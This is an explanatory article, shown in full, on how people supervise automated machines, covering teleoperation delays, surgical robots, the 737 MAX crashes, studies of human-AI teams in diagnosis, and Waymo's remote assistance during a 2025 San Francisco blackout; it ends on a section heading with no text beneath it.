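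People can still drive remotely with delays above 300 milliseconds, at least in a simulator. The one Trautmannsheimer and colleagues used had a loop delay of 413 milliseconds before they added any. With another 300 milliseconds, their 25 participants drove at almost the same average speed as before, provided the video was reasonably clear, though they corrected the steering more often than with 100 added. Crashes were 2.3 times as frequent with 300 milliseconds added as with 100, but there were so few that the data are consistent with anything from a decrease of about a third to a more than sevenfold increase.

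### Moving, waiting and moving again

People tend to correct twice when steering with a delay. A remote driver who is drifting right steers left, sees no change and steers further left. Both corrections then take effect, the car swings too far left, and the driver has to steer back to the right.

In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) put a delay between a remote arm and its controls. Without being told to, most operators made a movement, waited to see the result and then moved again. Ferrell could predict how long they would take from their performance without delay. The total is roughly the original time plus one delay for every wait, so a 20-second job with eight waits would take about 44 seconds with a three-second delay. In a later NASA simulation, people switched to the same method at delays of a quarter of a second or more. They took longer but lined things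 up just as accurately.

The method is too slow for Mars. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way between Earth and Mars, so eight waits would add between 48 minutes and almost six hours. Steering continuously would be worse. NASA's Perseverance rover has a top speed of only about 150 metres an hour, but it could travel 15 to 110 metres between photographing a rock and receiving a command to stop. Controllers therefore usually send a long list of instructions at once, and software on the rover picks a route between the rocks and stops the rover if something goes wrong.

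Engineers were working on this arrangement before any rover reached Mars. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1966) gave a simulated arm some simple decision-making ability, which the operator could use to supplement manual control. This was an early form of supervisory control, in which the operator has to send only goals over the slow link.

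Moving and waiting suits jobs in which little happens during the wait. It would not work on a busy road, where a car cannot stop every few metres.

### The da Vinci surgical robot

Remote operation can also be worthwhile when the operator is in the same room as the machine. A surgeon using the da Vinci robot usually sits a few metres from the patient, at a console connected by cable, so the delay is too short to matter. A camera with two lenses sends a magnified picture to each eye, which restores depth perception. The narrow view is less of a problem than it would be on a street, because the work occupies a few centimetres and colleagues at the table are watching the patient.

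The surgeon moves two hand controls, and the robot copies the movements on a smaller scale. At a setting of three to one, moving a hand three centimetres moves the instrument one centimetre. The computer also filters out tremor, and the instruments bend near the tip like a wrist, which ordinary keyhole instruments cannot do. These features allow finer movements in a tight space than unaided hands could make.

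Touch was the main thing surgeons lost by operating through the robot. For about two decades, they had to judge how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. The da Vinci 5, which US regulators cleared in 2024, offers instruments that measure force and let the surgeon feel some of it.

A surgical robot's finer movements do not guarantee a better operation. The ROLARR trial, published in 2017, randomly assigned 471 patients with rectal cancer to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

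Surgeons can also operate over long distances if the connection is good. In 2001 a team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, using a different robot and a dedicated fibre-optic line with a delay of about 155 milliseconds. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a telesurgery experiment, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds and began to move and pause, as Ferrell's operators had, until the researchers set a pace to prevent it. A surgeon might be able to stitch a wound by moving and pausing but could not safely deal with a bleeding artery.

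### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla uses remote driving to move stuck robotaxis. In its March 2026 reply to Senator Markey, the company calls this a last resort that avoids waiting for someone to reach the car. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. According to a stricter passage in the letter, remote driving begins only from a standstill. The car checks connection quality before it accepts commands.

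These limits are sensible because a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and the slower speed lets the operator stop, look and move again.

Operators have crashed nonetheless. By July 2026, Tesla had reported three such crashes to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*:

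- In July 2025, an operator took over a car in Austin that would not move forward, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, an operator in the same city hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, an operator was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

The first two cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The third crash caused minor damage and no injuries.

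Delay alone probably does not explain all of these. At 2 mph a car moves only 27 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, and the main problem with a stump hidden in grass is that the operator may not see it. Operators also take over in places the software could not handle, so their record should look worse than that of ordinary drivers.

Every remote intervention that appears in a crash report ended in a collision, as Electrek observes, because crash reports cover only collisions. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so outsiders cannot work out what share of interventions end in a crash.

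The count has since risen to five, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article published in November. The article found no remote-driving crashes in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, as expected, because their staff do not drive cars in service. Waymo does show that a large robotaxi fleet can operate without remote driving. Its reply to the senator describes one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

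Tesla may find remote driving harder to give up as it introduces the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that a small number of Cybercabs entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and opens an inquiry into how Tesla certified them. If a Cybercab is stranded on a railway crossing and its software cannot move it, a police officer cannot simply get in and drive it off, so someone has to move it remotely or send a recovery crew.

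### Household robots

Some makers of humanoid household robots use remote operators for chores that the robots' software cannot yet do. The Norwegian-American company 1X does this with NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO would reach American homes towards the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first. In late October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

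Many household objects are hard to handle without touch, and an operator who cannot feel a wine glass may crush it. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control. The hands could therefore limit their grip even when the operator feels nothing. Vargas adds that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Remote control is not an easy substitute for that autonomy, since Rea and Seo found that even turning a door knob was surprisingly difficult with current methods.

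Operators also produce training data. As an operator guides the robot's hand to a cup, the robot can record what its cameras see and how the operator moves at each moment. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the movement from the camera images. With enough examples, the robot may be able to pick up a cup without an operator. The network may also learn the operators' hesitations and clumsy grips, some of which come from delay and poor touch feedback.

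The subscription price suggests that 1X cannot depend on operators for long. At $20 an hour, the $499 monthly fee would pay for about 25 hours of an operator's time, or 50 minutes a day, and leave nothing for the robot. The company could hire operators where wages are lower, probably with a longer delay, or hand more of the work to software.

Operators who do the job well therefore help to train their replacement. They could also become moral crumple zones. If a robot spills hot oil, it is easier to blame the operator than a delay in the video or the lack of touch feedback.

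Customers, meanwhile, are letting a stranger look round their home. The cameras may show medicines, children and visitors who never agreed to be seen. When 1X opened orders in 2025, it said that owners would be able to choose when operators connected, put rooms off limits and have software blur people. These controls help protect against live viewing, but owners also need to know who keeps the recordings and for how long. Blurring also reduces safety, because the operator needs to see a toddler clearly enough to avoid one.

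Buyers may not know when a person is controlling a robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked the labels on ten promotional videos from six robot makers. Three videos, all from the company Figure, were labelled as showing autonomous operation. One had a partial label, five had no such label and one went unchecked. The check found no label indicating that a person was in control. The sample is small, and a missing label does not prove remote operation. But a video of a robot folding a shirt by remote control shows what its hands can do and gives almost no evidence of whether it could fold the shirt alone.

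## Continuous supervision by a person who watches

The machine does the steering, so the supervisor does not have to steer through a delayed video feed. The difficulty is staying ready for hours in case the machine makes a mistake.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) divides a supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. All five tasks occur on an ordinary airline flight.

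### The five tasks on a flight

For example, before flying from Madrid to Oslo, two pilots plan the route, altitude and fuel, and agree where to land if the weather turns bad. They then instruct the aircraft by typing the route into its flight management computer. Once the autopilot is flying, they monitor it by comparing the instruments with the plan, and they make small adjustments, such as slowing down when air traffic control asks. If the weather radar shows a thunderstorm ahead, they intervene, perhaps by selecting a new heading or flying by hand for a while, because the autopilot would follow the route into the storm. Afterwards they learn from the trip. If the computer began the descent too late because of a tailwind, they can start the next one earlier.

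The tasks repeat at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting take seconds, an intervention leads to new instructions within minutes, and a lesson may not affect a plan until the next flight. Sheridan's later list, on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website, adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. A thunderstorm needs little diagnosis, but a sudden drop in the airspeed reading needs more, because either the aircraft or the sensor could be at fault.

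### What a supervisor needs

Pilots need a correct picture of the situation, which researchers call situation awareness, and it takes time to build. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) noted that operators who ran industrial plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no such preparation.

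More data does not always help supervisors understand a situation. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted systems to show supervisors only the information relevant to a decision, in its clearest form, and to alert them to conditions that might need action. Ideally, the system would also show the likely results of each option.

Supervisors also need to know what the machine will do next. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not, because Boeing had left the flight-control software MCAS out of their manual. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres, and MCAS pushed it down. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wings and the air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings from take-off, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java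 Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft a day earlier. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Pilots could therefore survive the fault without knowing about MCAS, but it helped to have an extra person with time to think.

By March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about the software. When the fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that month, the pilots switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the backup wheel by hand. All 157 people on board died. The pilots knew about the software, but they had too little time and too little practice with a rarely used control. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots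 had taken more than ten in a simulator.

Bainbridge proposed that when a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. A person can respond to slower failures, provided that they have practised.

### Why watching fails

Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what people might expect. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do the parts the designers could not automate. These parts are often the hardest, and the people who must do them are out of practice.

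An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over after something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had learned by running older plants manually, experience their successors would never have.

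Checking the machine's decisions is hard even for an expert. A company may install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster. The supervisor then cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot can hold an aircraft level as ice builds up on a wing, until it reaches its limit and returns control to the pilots when the aircraft is about to roll.

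A supervisor's attention can also fail. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long radar operators could keep searching for faint signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, once a second, and pressed a key when they saw an occasional double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. Their performance declined little after that over the two-hour session.

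Bainbridge drew on this work to argue that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That claim is stronger than the clock results support, since the volunteers still caught about three-quarters of the jumps. But the jumps came every two or three minutes on average, whereas someone supervising a mature system may wait months for a failure and may have several machines to watch.

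The safety driver in the Tempe crash was alone in the car at night. She spent about a third of the drive looking down, and federal investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Police calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 43 feet short of the pedestrian. The investigators also criticised Uber, which had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked recordings from the camera that faced the driver.

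Research on ordinary drivers is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some experiments recorded many more glances away from the road when the automation was on. Some found a problem with mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

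A supervisor who is paying attention may still trust the machine too much. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to errors of omission and commission. A nurse makes an error of omission by overlooking a patient's falling blood pressure because no alarm has sounded, and an error of commission by giving the wrong drug because software recommended it. Approving software prompts without reading them is a related habit.

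Explanations do not necessarily remove the bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

Other supervisors trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that people act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Those who trust it too little waste time checking it or do the work themselves.

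### Better routine performance, worse failures

If supervisors lose skill and awareness as machines do more, they should cope worse when a highly automated system fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation runs from +1, if performance always rises with automation, to −1, if it always falls.

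| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and reduce workload, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall further.

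The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests people stay better prepared if they make the decisions themselves. The −0.90 figure is weak evidence, though, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure.

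Most of the participants were students. The rankings also leave out the size of each effect, so nobody can subtract one correlation from the other to find the best level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think such systems behave in essentially unpredictable ways.

Worse performance after a failure can also be acceptable if failures are rare. The person who takes over does not always do worse than someone who was in control throughout. In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings describes a small experiment on flying a military drone. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions. It could slow the response to a simulated accident, but the result was no worse than with manual control.

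### Whether adding a person improves results

Onnasch and colleagues compared different amounts of automation, but a company deciding whether to employ a supervisor needs to compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, as Hedges' g, so that they could combine experiments with different scoring systems. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

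Combining people with AI beat either alone by 0.46 when the people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed the people. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI judge this poorly. Showing an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference.

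The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 in tasks such as writing, although that gain could be due to chance.

These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so nearly all predate today's language models. In medicine, newer models have often outperformed physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians.

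Later trials show larger gains for physicians who use AI, but they still tend to score no better than the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant.

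In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician worked on some cases without AI, some with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and some with any resource they liked. AI help improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone.

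Many physicians left out good advice from the assistant. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they used it, so the physicians and the AI made partly different mistakes. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which penalised missing steps. Physicians may not have thought it was their job to list every piece of counselling and follow-up.

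*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone. The estimate is too imprecise to show that they were equal, because the assisted physicians' odds of success could have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the AI's.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 judgements of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Clinicians improved much more with AI on melanoma than on X-rays. But on a programming benchmark designed for collaboration, people working with AI did much better than either alone.

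The table compares that benchmark with the diagnosis trial and two of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. The figures are percentages of correct or successful answers.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Diagnosis (*From Tool to Teammate*) | 75 | 90 | 82–85 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |
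| Programming benchmark | 19 | 0.7 | 31 |

In these four cases, the combination outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone only where the person was better than the AI. The programming result may not last, because it depends on tasks the agent could hardly do.

A person can still improve the results of a stronger AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because the two made different errors that partly cancelled out. But the researchers combined the diagnoses mathematically, whereas a supervisor has to decide which opinion to follow and can lose the benefit by choosing badly.

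### When an override helps

A supervisor improves accuracy by correcting more errors than they introduce. In a hypothetical example with invented rates, a supervisor reviews 1,000 decisions, corrects 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions.

| Right before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 |
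| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 980 | 8 | 49 | 939 |

The same supervisor who improves a mediocre system's results makes a good system's results worse. To avoid making the best system in the table worse overall, the supervisor could turn only about one in 120 of its correct decisions into errors.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but often they are not. If the supervisor of a delivery robot can only stop it, an unnecessary stop may delay the delivery by a minute, while a missed hazard may injure someone. A supervisor who is usually wrong to intervene could still be worth having. Wrongly overriding a diagnosis is less safe than stopping a robot unnecessarily, because the patient may go without treatment.

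The supervisor also needs to fail on different cases from the machine. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this the main test of whether a second reader adds safety. If a doctor and a model both miss a rare disease because it looks like a common one, the doctor's review adds nothing. But a doctor who can see that the patient is struggling to breathe may know something missing from the model's data.

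Clinicians sometimes give correct AI output too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, yet on average they did not improve with its help, because they discounted its advice too heavily. According to *SimClinician* (2025), clinicians sometimes resist correct advice because of uncertainty and the risk to their reputation, which may partly explain the radiologists' behaviour.

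Supervisors can also be right to keep their own judgement when an AI disagrees. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians diagnosed cases and could revise their diagnoses after seeing an AI's suggestions. Some corrected their own errors, while others gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. When they kept their original diagnosis, it was more often correct than not, though individuals varied a lot. Telling supervisors to trust the AI more would therefore prevent some correct overrides as well as mistaken ones.

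### Displays, training, cameras and active tasks

Better displays can help supervisors notice a problem. Bainbridge suggested showing the target value of each measurement, sounding alarms for rare events and making automatic systems fail obviously instead of gradually. But people stop watching a display that almost never shows a fault, too many flashing lights confuse them, and someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the type of display changed the trade-off in their 18 experiments, but they had so little data that they were reluctant to conclude that displays do not matter.

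To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge proposed that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainers also have to teach general ways of solving problems. Supervisors of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice with real failures.

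Training people to question their own thinking is less promising. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which this approach, called cognitive forcing, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's criticism to their own field's standard remedies, including training and procedures. Bainbridge had already given the example of companies that train operators to follow instructions and then rely on those operators to supply the intelligence the instructions lack.

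Cameras can check whether supervisors are looking, but not whether they are thinking about what they see. Bainbridge noticed a similar weakness in the older practice of making operators keep a log, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it monitored drivers in real time and put two employees in each car. The second employee probably helps in ways a camera cannot, by watching the road too and giving the driver someone to talk to.

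Another approach is to give supervisors more to find. At many airports, software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners about each one right after they respond. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often just to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The airport method largely avoids this problem because screeners soon learn which threats were fake.

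Supervisors can also keep part of the task for themselves. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled the weapon's release than when the computer did everything. This fits the finding that people cope better with failures if they still choose the actions. But the extra work has to be useful. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

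Rajpurkar would divide the cases instead. The AI would read those it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. This would give clinicians real decisions to make and stop them from introducing errors into the cases the AI reads best, but nobody would catch the AI when it is confident and wrong.

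## Remote assistance when the machine asks for help

Robotaxi companies already divide the work roughly as Rajpurkar proposes for X-rays. Waymo's software drives, and a person gets involved only when the car sends a question. Nobody has to watch uneventful trips, but the person's answer can come late or be wrong.

### A request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks where the cones are arranged unusually, and its software cannot determine which lane is closed. The car sends the question to a remote agent, who sees live video from its outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

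Waymo told Senator Markey that agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, but gave no exact figure. Meanwhile, the car may stop or keep moving, and its software continues to interpret the scene. A few more metres of road often make the pattern clear. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The cars also send some requests as an extra check when the software could proceed with confidence.

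Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. For harder ones, an agent can mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The software compares the advice with current conditions and can reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits to take a proposed path because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make room, and the agent proposes that it rejoin the road.

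The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car in the fleet. If advice does not get a car moving, Waymo sends someone to collect it.

Motional arranges the exchange a little differently. Its reply to the senator describes a car that stops safely and sends a proposed plan with its request, so the agent can approve the plan or suggest another. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but now account for about 6%, because its software has become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

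Waymo's remote agents do not watch cars between requests, so they avoid much of the boredom that makes safety drivers inattentive. But an agent starts with no knowledge of the scene and has only seconds to understand it. An agent also cannot correct a mistake that the software fails to flag, so the arrangement depends on how well the software detects its own uncertainty. If a car headed for wet concrete without sending a request, a remote agent would not see the problem, though a safety driver might.

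Because the car drives itself, a late answer mainly causes delay, though a car waiting in a traffic lane also delays other people.

### How many cars one person can help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. About half the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A specialist team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

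Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can look after the fan-out:

machines per person = (time a machine can be left alone + time one intervention takes) ÷ time one intervention takes

If a delivery robot can run for nine minutes between interventions and each intervention takes one minute, an employee can look after (9 + 1) ÷ 1 = 10 robots. Cutting the intervention to 30 seconds raises the number to 19. Better screens that shorten interventions can therefore let the same staff support a larger fleet, even if the robots need help just as often.

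Waymo publishes neither of the times in the formula. If we assume a request takes an agent 20 seconds, a ratio of 43 vehicles per agent is sustainable as long as each car goes about 14 minutes between requests.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the machines need help one after another, never at the same time. Real requests bunch together, and pooling the agents reduces the resulting delays. Suppose requests arrive at random and keep the agents busy 90% of the time. In a standard queueing model, if each agent handles only their own 43 cars, a request waits about a minute and a half on average. If 70 agents share the whole fleet, the average wait is about one second, because at least one agent is free about 70% of the time and the queue moves quickly when all of them are busy.

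A large pool of agents can therefore run close to its limit with almost no sign of strain. Passengers and managers may see only prompt answers until there are more requests than the agents can handle.

Outsiders cannot tell how close Waymo runs to that limit. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often people intervene, and all seven refused to say. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it was immaterial because cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility said companies measure interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead.

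Waymo has a point about the raw number of requests. But the senator also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan, and requests the car resolved by itself would not count towards that. Companies could publish this proportion using a common definition.

Staffing numbers are a poor guide to how often the vehicles ask for help. At 20 seconds a request, 70 agents could answer about 2.1 million requests a week, or about five for each of the 400,000 weekly trips that Waymo reported in February. But the same agents could also be answering one request every 20 trips and spending most of their time waiting.

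Waymo says requests for help per mile have fallen as its software has improved. Expansion may counter this decline. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars kept encountering unexpected situations as the company expanded to 15 American cities.

### When requests outrun the agents

The table shows what happens as requests become more frequent. The 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles are Waymo's figures, but the request rates and the 20 seconds per request are assumptions. At 20 seconds each, an agent can handle 180 requests an hour, so 70 agents can handle 12,600, or 4.2 per vehicle.

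| Requests per vehicle per hour | Requests arriving per hour | Requests agents can answer per hour | Growth of the backlog per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,000 | 12,600 | None |
| 4.2 | 12,600 | 12,600 | At the limit |
| 6 | 18,000 | 12,600 | 5,400 |

At six requests per vehicle, the queue grows by about 90 requests in the first minute, and the next car to join it waits about 26 seconds. If waiting cars send no further requests, the backlog would level off within about half an hour at roughly 830 cars, each waiting about four minutes. If they all waited in traffic lanes, more than a quarter of the fleet would be blocking the road.

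On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but its cars sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that this was right. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, which left some cars waiting in streets that were already congested.

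City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). At the March hearing, officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. Waymo had told state regulators in January that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*).

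The blackout was local, so most of Waymo's fleet was driving in other cities under normal conditions, but a small part of a fleet can overload the agents who serve all of it. Suppose 2,500 cars elsewhere each sent one request an hour, leaving agents able to answer 10,100 more. If 500 cars were in the dark area, they would use nearly all of that capacity by each sending a request every three minutes. A car that met a dark signal every minute could reach this rate by checking with an agent at one signal in three.

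Waymo's explanation is probably incomplete. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a 20-second request, 70 agents could have answered them all in about 33 minutes. For a long backlog to form, the answers must have taken longer, the cars must have sent other requests as well, or fewer agents must have been available. The last possibility is plausible because Waymo sends each request only to agents certified for that type.

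Some cars may also have lost contact. The outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggested this possibility and two others in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the cars might have rejected everything the agents proposed, or Waymo might have managed its queue badly. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who took requests strictly in order could answer a car that was unable to move until another car, much further down the queue, had moved.

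Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. This is mostly right, since a car that stops and sends a request for confirmation is doing what its designers intended. But the designers also chose when it should send one. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, as a precaution, and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

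Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less checking. It could have employed more agents instead, but handling 18,000 requests an hour would take 100 people rather than 70, and the extra 30 would have little to do on most days. Sharing the information is the better remedy for a blackout because thousands of cars may need the same information, and one message can give it to all of them. It would help less in an earthquake, when one car might face a collapsed wall and the next a burst water main.

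The backlog also slowed Waymo's phone line for emergency crews, according to a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Fire crews were therefore more likely to meet a stalled car when it was harder to reach anyone who could help. City officials objected to having emergency workers move the cars, and Waymo agreed that it had relied on those workers too much.

Moving a single car by hand can work well. At the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer climbed into a Waymo, disengaged its software with the company's help and drove it into a parking garage. Waymo estimated that this took less than three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). At that rate, clearing 20 cars would take one officer up to an hour.

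A car that can get off the road without help causes much less trouble when the agents are busy. Smith wants the industry standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. He thinks a robotaxi that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 of the standard scale, which relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4, where the car must reach safety by itself. Waymo did eventually direct its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. If more of them had parked before sending requests to the agents, the backlog would mainly have delayed passengers, although parking spaces are hard to find in gridlock.

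### A wrong answer about a school bus

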